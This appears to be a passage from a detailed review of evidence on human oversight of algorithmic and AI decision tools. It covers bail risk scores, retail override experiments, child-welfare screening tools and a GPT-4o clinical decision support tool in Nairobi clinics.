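The judge decided 943 cases without the PSA. In 659 of them, the judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation, so any mistakes were the same too. In 195, the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond. Researchers can see how those defendants behaved, and so which choice was right. In the remaining 89, the judge imposed cash bail and the PSA recommended a signature bond, so nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved with a signature bond. Following the PSA in these cases could have done anything from sparing 89 people unnecessary cash bail, if none would have committed crimes, to adding 89 harmful releases, if all would have.

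Those 89 cases are 9.4% of the total, so this arm alone would leave a range 9.4 percentage points wide for each kind of mistake. In the other arm, the judge sometimes gave signature bonds to the sort of defendant who received cash bail in this one, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could combine the two arms to narrow each range to about 6 points.

Even with that uncertainty, the PSA alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, by 6.7 to 12.7 cases per 100 defendants. This difference was statistically significant, but the difference in harmful releases was not. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the range for total mistakes favours the judge, but the advantage is not statistically significant. For non-white defendants, however, the PSA alone made significantly more mistakes in total than the judge alone.

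The conclusion for all defendants therefore depends on *ℓ*, which measures how bad unnecessary cash bail is relative to a harmful release. The whole estimated range favours the judge when *ℓ* exceeds about 0.6, but after allowing for chance, the evidence clearly favours the judge only when *ℓ* is at least 1.78. The comparison is inconclusive for anyone who thinks a new crime is worse than an unnecessary demand for bail. The researchers tested values of *ℓ* from 0.01 to 100, and the evidence did not clearly favour the PSA at any of them.

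The comparison is somewhat biased against the PSA. Its recommendation considers missed court dates as well as crime, but this analysis counts only new crimes, so cash bail counts as unnecessary for a defendant who would have missed a court date without committing a crime. This rule applies to the judge too, but it lowers the PSA's results more because the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judge imposed it in only 25%. The short follow-up also favours the judge, who was more lenient, because counting later crimes would have made some of the cash bail look justified.

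Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, a language model with public weights, as a replacement for the judge. They gave it the PSA's inputs, asked it to weigh the risks against unnecessary incarceration, and had it choose between release and cash bail. It chose unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge did, with no significant difference in harmful releases. In the preprint, it also made more mistakes in total. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because Llama 3 is now old and received only the facts in the PSA, while the judge could also use anything else that came up at the hearing. The judge never saw Llama 3's answers, so we can't tell from the trial whether they would have been useful as advice.

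The PSA results show that human oversight can beat automation even when the AI does not improve the human's decisions. The judge with the PSA imposed between 4.2 and 10.2 fewer unnecessary cash bails per 100 defendants than the PSA alone would have, so the oversight effect was positive for this kind of mistake. By the best estimate, the judge's advantage over the PSA was at least as large in cases where the judge did not see the score. The benefit came from having a judge decide, and the trial gives no sign that the judge needed the PSA. A court that compared only the judge with the PSA against the PSA alone might credit the PSA with some of this benefit.

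The researchers also found no significant evidence that seeing the PSA's recommendation made the judge better at choosing which recommendations to reject. This was true both for cases where the PSA recommended cash bail and for cases where it recommended a signature bond.

### Judges who overrule a score well or badly

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, studied 62 judges in a different American court system who could overrule a risk score when deciding bail. Most of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, but a minority did better.

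Angelova, Dobbie and Yang relied on the court's random assignment of cases to judges rather than randomising who saw the score. Each judge should therefore receive a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release more of them than others. Comparing the judges reveals something about the defendants whom stricter judges detain.

Suppose a strict judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 140 misbehave. A lenient judge with 1,000 similar defendants releases 800, of whom 175 misbehave. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, plus 100 more, then 35 of those extra 100 misbehave. So about 35% of the defendants on whom the two judges differ would misbehave if released. Researchers can use estimates like this to work out how an algorithm would have done in place of the strict judge.

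This method assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge releases, an assumption the Dane County trial does not need. If the two judges worry about different kinds of defendant, the 35% figure no longer describes a well-defined group. The example also includes 200 defendants whom neither judge releases, so how they would behave if released remains unknown.

In return, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's method can compare individual judges, whereas the Dane County analysis treats the court as a single decision-maker. They also asked a different question, whether judges' overrides improved on the algorithm, which concerns the oversight effect. Their comparison does not show whether the same judges would have decided better or worse without a score.

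The findings are compatible. The Dane County judge may resemble the minority of judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study who improved on the algorithm, or the PSA may have been easier to improve on. The studies also measured performance differently. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, the Angelova study looked at misconduct among released defendants, while much of the PSA's poor performance in Dane County came from unnecessary cash bail.

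To find out why some judges did better, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang collected facts from the case files, including aggravating circumstances, the defendant's address and the pretrial officer's recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these facts helped a model predict the decisions of the judges who beat the algorithm, but not those of the judges who did worse than it. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge with an adult victim. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct.

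This suggests that good overrides depend on useful facts that the score leaves out. Access to extra facts isn't enough, since the worse judges had them too and gave weight to an unhelpful one. The evidence is only suggestive because the sample has just 62 judges. Some would beat the algorithm by luck in any such sample, although luck alone would not readily explain why their decisions followed the case files differently.

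The average effect of oversight across a court could hide these differences. If most judges make the algorithm's decisions worse and a few improve them, requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would remove the useful overrides along with the harmful ones. A court could instead give discretion only to the better judges, but it would face the selective labels problem when trying to identify them.

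### Other evidence from courts

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on decisions about pretrial release and sentencing. Their review is not an exhaustive search of the literature, and most of its evidence comes from the United States.

The most favourable evidence comes from a 2019 analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, which combined 22 observational studies. With risk tools, the odds of incarceration were 37% lower and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower. Reductions of that size would lower an incarceration rate of 40% to about 30%, and a reoffending rate of 25% to about 22%. These would be worthwhile improvements, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Many studies of this kind compare a court before and after it adopts a tool, and courts often adopt tools as part of wider reforms that could reduce incarceration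 by themselves.

Laboratory experiments avoid that problem, but their participants aren't judges. In one by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, by Green and Chen, advice made people's predictions more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm's. Green and Chen's result is a positive prediction effect and a negative oversight effect, the opposite of the pattern for unnecessary cash bail in Dane County. The participants received summaries of each case, so they had few chances to notice anything useful that the algorithm had missed.

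Judges in Virginia also often departed from a risk tool that recommended alternatives to jail for low-risk offenders. Stevenson and Doleac found that these departures were related to the offender's age, employment, marital status and race, and that Black offenders tended to receive harsher ones. The tool's influence shrank over time, which is evidence against the common fear that judges will come to follow such tools without thinking. But judges who ignore a tool may not have good reasons to disagree with it.

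An influential study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) gives a much more optimistic picture of what algorithms could do. They trained a machine-learning model on bail cases and simulated the results of letting it make the decisions. To estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, they used the random assignment of cases to judges of differing leniency, and they tried several assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained. In their simulations, the model reduced crime, which they measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or incarceration by up to 41.9%.

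The judges in that study released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A second model, trained to imitate the judges, did better than they did. It copied their usual reasoning but not their day-to-day inconsistency, so the judges probably did worse partly because they treated similar cases differently.

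This is consistent with the poor result for the PSA, because the algorithms were different. The PSA is a simple tool designed for use in many places, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues fitted their model to the court system they studied. A better algorithm might make better decisions than the judge in Dane County too. But the simulated gains depend on the court carrying out the algorithm's decisions, and a judge who only receives its advice may reject much of it. In Dane County, the judge rejected almost half of the PSA's recommendations for cash bail.

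## Retail buyers and child-welfare screeners who could override

The Dane County trial randomised whether the judge saw a score, but the judge's decision always stood. To measure directly how experts' power to overrule a model affects outcomes, an organisation has to set aside their decisions in some randomly chosen cases and compare the results. A shop can do this more easily than a court.

Suppose a tool makes a recommendation in every case and an expert may change it. In a random half of the cases the organisation carries out the expert's decision, and in the other half it carries out the tool's recommendation. Wherever the expert would have accepted the recommendation, both halves do the same thing, so on average those cases add nothing to the difference. All of it comes from overrides:

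difference in average result = share of cases overridden × average gain per override.

If experts override 20% of recommendations, and average profit is $1 per case lower when their decisions stand than when the tool's recommendations do, then each override loses $5 on average. The $1 difference is the oversight effect. The half of the cases in which overrides don't take effect shows what would have happened without them. The design can't show whether the tool improved experts' decisions, because they all use it.

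### Car parts

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, report an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's tool flagged products to remove from particular stores, and its merchants, who manage the product range, could decide to keep them. For each product, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of the stores and the merchant in the rest. The experiment covered 4,397 products and 2,815 stores.

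On average, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. Because the retailer randomised stores separately for each product, the loss can't be due to the merchants' products being harder to sell. The overrides lowered profitability on mature and declining products but raised it on products whose sales were still growing.

Firms let managers override such tools because managers may have private information, or relevant facts missing from the tool's data. One would expect this information to matter for products whose sales are growing. A new part has a short sales history, but a merchant may know that the cars it fits are about to reach the age at which the original part wears out. For an old part, the sales record already contains most of the relevant information.

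The pattern doesn't prove that private information was the cause. A tool that projects past sales forward will underrate any product with rising sales, so a merchant who kept every growing product could beat it without knowing anything about cars. The retailer could fix that weakness by improving the tool, but a better model of the same data wouldn't replace merchants who had facts the tool lacked.

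Either way, the best policy is probably a mix of discretion and automation. In one of the robustness checks, following the tool on mature and declining products gained about 1.4 and 2.1 times as much per product and store as following it on all products, while following it on growing products lost about 5.4 times that amount. These figures are consistent only if growing products made up roughly 6% to 15% of the cases, which means that following the tool on all but growing products would have gained about 35% to 80% more than following it everywhere. The retailer would need to confirm this on new products before relying on it.

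### A model that employees could read

DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) tested whether people override a model more skilfully when they can see how it works. They studied employees at a large multinational fashion company who decided how many products to send to each store, and compared a model the employees could interpret with one they couldn't.

Employees accepted fewer recommendations from the readable model, and their decisions turned out worse. MIT Sloan says they accepted more from the unreadable model because it was "harder to question and interrogate".

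This result is evidence about readability only if the two models were about equally accurate. If the unreadable model had been more accurate, employees would have been right to accept more of its advice, and stores would have had better stock whether or not employees understood it. DeStefano and colleagues describe the models as similar in performance, which makes that explanation less likely, though models with similar averages can still differ on particular products.

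The researchers' explanation is overconfident troubleshooting. Employees who could follow the readable model's logic overestimated how well they understood the business behind it, so they changed recommendations that were already good. The resulting losses outweighed any gains from catching the model's errors. The readers of head scans also lost accuracy by rejecting correct advice, but for the retail employees, being able to see the model's reasoning seems to have encouraged the rejections.

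The two models differed in more than readability. Employees knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the unreadable one, which may have made them trust it. The experiment also compared two different models rather than one model with and without an explanation, so it gives reason for caution about readable models more than it measures the effect of explanations.

A study of pricing managers at Zara found that clearer information can also reduce overrides. According to IESE Insight, most managers departed from the pricing tool more often when they had too many recommendations to check, which is hard to explain if they were acting on private information. Zara then gave them easier-to-interpret feedback on the revenue they had achieved, and the managers who had overridden the tool most began to follow it more. This feedback showed them the results of their own decisions. Employees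 at the other fashion company had a clearer view of the model, which gave them grounds to dispute its recommendations but no evidence about whether they or the model was right.

### A fault in Allegheny County

A child-protection agency can't run an experiment that ignores its staff's judgment at random, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, partly substituted for one.

Screeners on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to send an investigator to a family. They know what the caller has alleged and can look up the family's records. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has also given them a score from 1 to 20. The tool uses one model to predict whether the agency will remove a child from home and another to predict whether someone will report the child again. The score is the highest result from either model for any child in the call. If a child's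 removal score is 18 or more, the tool marks the investigation as mandatory, although a screener can decline it with a supervisor's approval. The screeners see no explanation of the score.

For part of the tool's first 17 months, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, and the tool calculated scores from them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores screeners saw with corrected scores calculated later. Most of the errors were small, but some were large enough to change whether an investigation counted as mandatory.

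The most informative comparison is between calls that displayed similar scores but had different corrected ones. If screeners had simply followed the number on the screen, they would have investigated the same share of each group. For displayed scores between 11 and 15, they did nothing of the kind:

| Displayed score | Calls investigated | Investigated calls that led to services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | almost 60% | more than half |
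| Correct or too high | about 30% | about 15% |

Screeners must therefore have been using other information, such as the caller's account or the county's database records, which were still correct. This information was useful, since investigators also found more need in the families whose scores were too low. But the screeners may never have noticed that a score was wrong. They would have produced the same results if they had judged each call mainly on the allegation and given the score little weight.

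### What the fault cannot identify

To find out how far wrong scores misled screeners, we need the reverse comparison, between families with the same corrected score but different displayed scores. This comparison isn't as good as an experiment, because the errors weren't random. In a follow-up of the same name, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) could partly predict them from the features of a case.

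In their regressions, among families with the same corrected score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low. The fault probably tended to affect families who were at higher risk than even their corrected scores suggested, since a score that was too low would hardly have led to more investigations. When investigators visited these families, the odds that they offered services or reopened a case were about 2.8 times as high as for other families.

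The data don't establish Fogliato and colleagues' conclusion that the screeners avoided errors of omission, meaning that they didn't overlook children whom the tool had wrongly scored as safe. In an invented example, screeners investigate 60% of the affected families but would have investigated 70% if they had seen the correct scores, so the fault causes them to miss ten of every hundred affected families. If they investigate 50% of the unaffected families whose scores match the affected families' corrected scores, the affected families still have the higher investigation rate, as they do in the real data.

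Too few calls were wrongly marked mandatory to show how screeners responded to such errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that screeners investigated 66% of all calls marked mandatory but only 57% of those marked by mistake, which suggests that they recognized some of the mistakes. The later paper reports only 41 such calls, and a rate of 57% among 41 calls has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. In that paper's regression, which suggests the opposite, the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for wrongly marked calls as for similar unmarked ones (p = 0.02, above the paper's threshold of 0.01). Even if that effect is real, the mark may not have persuaded screeners. They had to ask a supervisor before they could ignore it, and some may have found it easier to investigate.

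Comparing the years before and after the tool arrived gives some evidence about the prediction effect. The share of calls that screeners investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those whose corrected scores qualified for the mandatory mark, and fell from 61% to 49% among the others. Out of every 100 calls, the number investigated fell from 63 to 57, while the number that led to services or a reopened case rose from about 16 to about 19, so fewer investigations found more families in need. But other things may have changed over the same period, and nobody saw what investigators would have found in the families left alone, just as nobody sees what detained defendants would have done if released.

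De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation might have exposed the fault, since a screener who saw "no earlier reports" listed for a family with a thick file would have known something was wrong. They also think it might have hidden the fault, because screeners who trusted the listed reasons might have stopped opening the file. Nobody has tested either possibility. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, and new staff might be less practised at reading the records themselves.

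### Racial gaps with and without the screeners

Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened in Allegheny County if the tool had made the decisions. The county later gave the researchers better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in an *Extended Analysis* of the paper. These are the revised figures, for calls where screeners had a choice:

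| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The gap in the screeners' decisions was 10.8 points smaller than it would have been under the tool alone. The original data gave almost the same difference, 11 points. But the gap was about as wide before the tool was introduced as after, so the screeners kept the tool from adding to the existing disparity but did not reduce it.

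The tool's larger gap may also come partly from the rule the researchers chose for it, under which 58% of children would have been investigated, compared with about 47% under the screeners. Fogliato and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the number of investigations constant. Between calls that involved a Black child and all other calls, they found a gap of 15 points for the tool alone and 9 points for the screeners, before and after the tool was introduced. The screeners responded to the score in the same way for both groups and also relied on other facts, so their smaller gap did not come from overriding the score more often for one group.

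A smaller gap doesn't prove that decisions improved, because the children in the two groups may have faced different levels of danger. When accuracy was measured directly, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the screeners in the original analysis but 2 points less accurate in the revised one, and Stapleton and colleagues concluded that the data could not show which was better. "Accuracy" here means predicting later removals and reports, and the agency's own decision to investigate can influence both.

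### A randomised trial with hospital records

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in Colorado. They randomised access to a risk score for 4,681 children reported to one of the state's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022. They then followed the children through statewide hospital records, which gave them an outcome that the agency does not control.

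Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams saw the tool's score, from 1 to 20, for the risk that the agency would remove the child from home within two years. Families kept the same assignment if someone reported them again. The workers knew what kind of data the tool used but saw no reasons for a particular score. The trial therefore compares unaided decisions with decisions aided by a prediction alone.

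Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit linked to abuse or neglect into a harm index, measured in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 | −0.05 SD (p = 0.046) |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.17 | −0.03, or 21% (p = 0.068) |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −0.9 points, or 60% (p = 0.004) |

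This is the best evidence from the public-sector studies that a prediction improved people's lives, but it is less solid than it looks from the 21% figure alone. The 95% interval for injuries runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. The researchers had specified the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index that combines them or the analysis of the worst 1%. In that analysis, about 20 fewer children had extremely high harm than the roughly 35 expected without the score. All six kinds of visit became less common, which is reassuring, but they overlap and so aren't six separate confirmations.

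Surprisingly, the score helped by changing which children the teams investigated at each level of the score. They still investigated about 30% of children, and they didn't investigate high-scoring children more often. Among the children they left alone, the harm index was 0.06 SD lower when teams had seen the score (significant only at the 10% level). Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6% when teams hadn't seen the score. The investigators didn't have the score themselves, so it probably didn't make them search harder.

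Nearly everything in the score came from records the workers could already read, so Guo and colleagues' proof implies that an ideal reader would have gained nothing from it. But the workers had only minutes to spend on each family. Grimon and Mills think the score saved them from digging through the history and left them more time for the new allegation, which the tool did not use. The meeting notes give this some support. Teams with the score were 4.3 percentage points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new" or "prior" (p = 0.039), and the benefit was concentrated in complicated cases.

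Perhaps any number on the screen would have prompted the same discussion. For 11% of the children assigned to the score, workers tried to look it up and found it temporarily unavailable. Those children did no better than the control group, which suggests that workers had to see a score for the children to benefit, but it doesn't show that the score had to be accurate. Testing that would require showing workers a random or outdated score, which few agencies would agree to do.

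### Would the score have done better alone?

The trial had no group in which the tool decided, because state law requires an investigation after certain allegations, whatever the family's history. Grimon and Mills instead estimated a best case for the tool. They ranked the children in the control group by score and assumed the agency had investigated the top 30%. As in the Dane County analysis, they needed further assumptions only where the tool and the workers disagreed. They assumed that children whom only the workers would have investigated would have been no worse off without the investigation. For children whom only the tool would have selected, they subtracted an assumed benefit of investigation and tried a range of values for it.

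Children did better when workers had the score than in this best case, as long as a visit lowered harm by less than about 1 SD. For comparison, children whom the agency removed from home had an index only about half an SD higher than the others. The difference between the workers and the best case was not statistically significant, so oversight may have had no effect on children's health. However, the assumptions favour the tool, so a large negative effect is unlikely. The abstract's statement that people and algorithm together "would outperform algorithmic automation" is a reasonable guess but has not been established.

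The researchers also examined the cases closest to overrides, in which workers did not investigate a child with the maximum score of 20. These children later had a harm index almost 0.6 SD above average when workers did not have the score, but only about 0.1 SD above average when workers had seen it and still decided against a visit (p = 0.070 for the difference). Good overrides should produce this pattern, in which the high-scoring children whom workers pass over mostly turn out to be in no special danger.

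The results on race are much less certain, because only 170 of the children were Black. Without the score, the agency investigated Black children about 20 percentage points more often than others. The score reduced their investigation rate by 13 points, but this estimate is imprecise. Relying on the tool alone would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did.

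A second trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), randomised whether supervisors saw a risk score for 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw it increased services and foster placements for the children with the highest scores and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, a benefit that seems to have come about differently from those in the Colorado trial. Fewer reports are weaker evidence than hospital visits, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the family that people were reporting. Like the Colorado trial, this one measured what the score added to human decisions and had no group in which the score decided alone.

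In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found from verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. Supervisors who react mainly to the highest scores would fit this finding. A decision that departs from a mid-range score is hardly an override, because nobody had treated the score as advice.

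### A legal power to override

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can disregard, override or reverse an output. This requirement was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company can prove that overseers have this power by pointing to an override button, and can count from a log how often they use it, but frequent overrides don't necessarily improve decisions. The car-parts merchants overrode their system freely and lost money. If an organisation can safely let the system decide some cases, the most direct test is to randomise whether the person's or the system's decision stands, as the retailer did. If it can't, it could plant known errors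 at random among realistic practice cases, which would remove the main weakness of the Allegheny data, and check that overseers reject wrong outputs much more often than right ones. It could also follow up the real cases in which overseers overrode the system, as Grimon and Mills did with the children who scored 20, using an outcome that the overseers don't decide.

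## Clinics in Nairobi: from fewer errors to patients' health

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, provide most of the care, often with no senior colleague to consult. Two large studies there tested AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to check clinicians' notes during a visit. The first mainly measured clinicians' errors, and the second tested whether patients did better.

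### How AI Consult works

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool. Whenever a clinician finishes one part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can then leave the plan unchanged.

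One published consultation went as follows:

1. A clinician saw a child of two and a half who had vomited four times and had an inflamed throat but no fever.
2. A blood test showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells, which are signs of anaemia. A rapid test for streptococcus, a common bacterial cause of sore throats, was negative.
3. The clinician entered acute bacterial tonsillitis as the diagnosis.
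4. AI Consult raised a red warning because the diagnosis did not address the anaemia. It suggested looking for a cause, such as iron deficiency, and adding anaemia to the plan.
5. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses.

The warning did not mention the negative streptococcus test, and the diagnosis of bacterial tonsillitis stayed in the record.

A warning can also prompt the clinician to examine the patient again. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR story, describes a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow warning about the baby's fast heart rate led the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, to listen to the heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

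### Fewer errors in the notes

The first study ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025 at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. The study compared 57 clinicians who had it with 49 who did not, over about 39,600 visits. (The published total, 39,849, seems to come from swapping two digits in one group's count.)

A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis.

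From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3%). The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Many of these errors were probably minor, since the definition includes choosing a broader antibiotic than the patient needed.

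The physicians saw only the notes, so the same decision may look better when the clinician documents it well. AI Consult encourages clinicians to write fuller notes, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Errors in the history, which depend heavily on what the clinician writes down, fell the most, by 32%.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, wrote care plans for 660 patients, read a language model's feedback and revised the plans. A physician then examined each patient independently and assessed both plans. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations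 and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

The Kano result does not prove that only the notes improved in Nairobi, because the health workers in Kano had less training than Penda's clinicians and got feedback from a different tool. Some of the changes at Penda also clearly affected care, such as when a clinician cancelled an unnecessary antibiotic for a toddler with diarrhoea. But ratings based on notes may overstate how much decisions improved, by an unknown amount.

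### The same model after coaching

For the first month, clinicians had some training but little encouragement to act on the warnings. They often ignored red warnings because they did not realise how important these were, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025).

In March, Penda began coaching the clinicians who had the tool. Colleagues who used it well gave advice, and managers praised good use. Penda told clinicians how often they left a red warning unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. It also urged them to write their notes during the visit, because a warning helps little once the patient has gone to collect the medicine.

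The software ran silently for the control group, recording warnings without showing them. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning. After coaching began, the share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed at about 40% among those who did not. Most of the error reductions grew too:

| Reduction in errors with AI Consult (95% interval) | First month | After coaching began |
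|---|---|---|
| History | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Penda used GPT-4o throughout, so a better model does not explain the change. But besides the coaching, Penda made other changes during the first month. It rewrote the model's instructions, adjusted the threshold for warnings and cut the average response time to under three seconds. Early on, red warnings had not always appeared reliably. Clinicians also had more practice with the tool by March.

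Chance is another possible explanation. A rough test based on the published intervals gives p ≈ 0.07 for the change in the treatment effect and p ≈ 0.18 for the change in the diagnosis effect.

The fall in unresolved warnings is clearer, but it partly measures how well clinicians met the model's criteria. Ratings of the notes by GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, while physicians' ratings showed 12.7%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that notes written to suit one language model may also get better ratings from another.

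The contrast therefore supports crediting the whole workflow, including the speed and timing of warnings and the effort to get staff to use them, but it does not show how much the coaching contributed. The coaching included discussions of real cases, so it might have improved care even without the tool. A factorial design could test this by giving some clinicians the tool, some the coaching, some both and some neither.

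Older research suggests that showing advice automatically may matter more than coaching clinicians. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, 2018) covered 66 trials that compared versions of computerised advice. Clinicians followed recommended practice much more often when the advice appeared automatically than when they had to request it. Adding measures aimed at staff made only a slight difference. Penda's earlier version of AI Consult ran only when clinicians pressed a button, which they did in about 60% of visits.

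### Did patients do better?

In the first study, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool's help said about a week later that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not significant (p = 0.23), and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

The NPR story covered a second trial, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care and dying. Researchers telephoned the patients, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the possible failures without knowing who had used the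 tool.

| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08, p = 0.13). Michigan Public describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Before adjustment, the failure rate was slightly higher with the tool than without it.

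An adjustment can reverse a result when the groups are spread unevenly across clinics. Suppose the tool cuts failures by a quarter everywhere, from 4% to 3% at one clinic and from 1% to 0.75% at another. If 60% of the patients treated with the tool attend the first clinic, but 30% of those treated without it do, the overall failure rates are 2.1% with the tool and 1.9% without it. The real groups were also uneven. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjustment is therefore reasonable, but a benefit that appears only after it is weak evidence.

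The researchers estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

Reviewers again rated the notes of clinicians with the tool more highly for diagnosis and treatment. But the trial found no clear change in several decisions, including antibiotic prescribing for fever and treatment for high blood pressure. In a later, unplanned analysis, antibiotic spending fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

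The second trial added no incentives to follow the warnings. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 195 of the 1,000 and partly followed another 573. The panel considered 716 of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. Even if those included all 195 cases in which clinicians fully followed the warning, the panel considered at least 521 of the other 805 decisions unjustified. Letting clinicians ignore warnings may therefore have reduced the benefit. But safe advice isn't always useful, and Njeri told NPR that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time.

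The trial may also have underestimated the tool's effect. It began four days after the first study ended and seems to have assigned clinicians to groups again, so some in the control group had probably already used AI Consult and learned from it.

### From a better decision to a better outcome

A correct decision doesn't always change a patient's health. Many illnesses seen in primary care clear up whatever the clinician does, as co-author Alastair Denniston points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. When an illness does need treatment, the right medicine may not work, or the patient may not take it.

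Here is an illustration that starts from the fall in treatment errors in the first study. The fractions are invented.

| Per 1,000 patients | Number |
|---|---|
| Treatment errors avoided | 72 |
| The illness would not have cleared up by itself (one in five) | 14.4 |
| The patient also follows the better plan (two in three) | 9.6 |
| The better plan prevents a treatment failure (one in five) | 1.9 |

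So 72 fewer errors lead to about two fewer failures, which lowers the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.8%. In a trial with about 4,650 patients per group, that means roughly 84 failures instead of 93. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between two such groups by about 13 failures, enough to hide the benefit.

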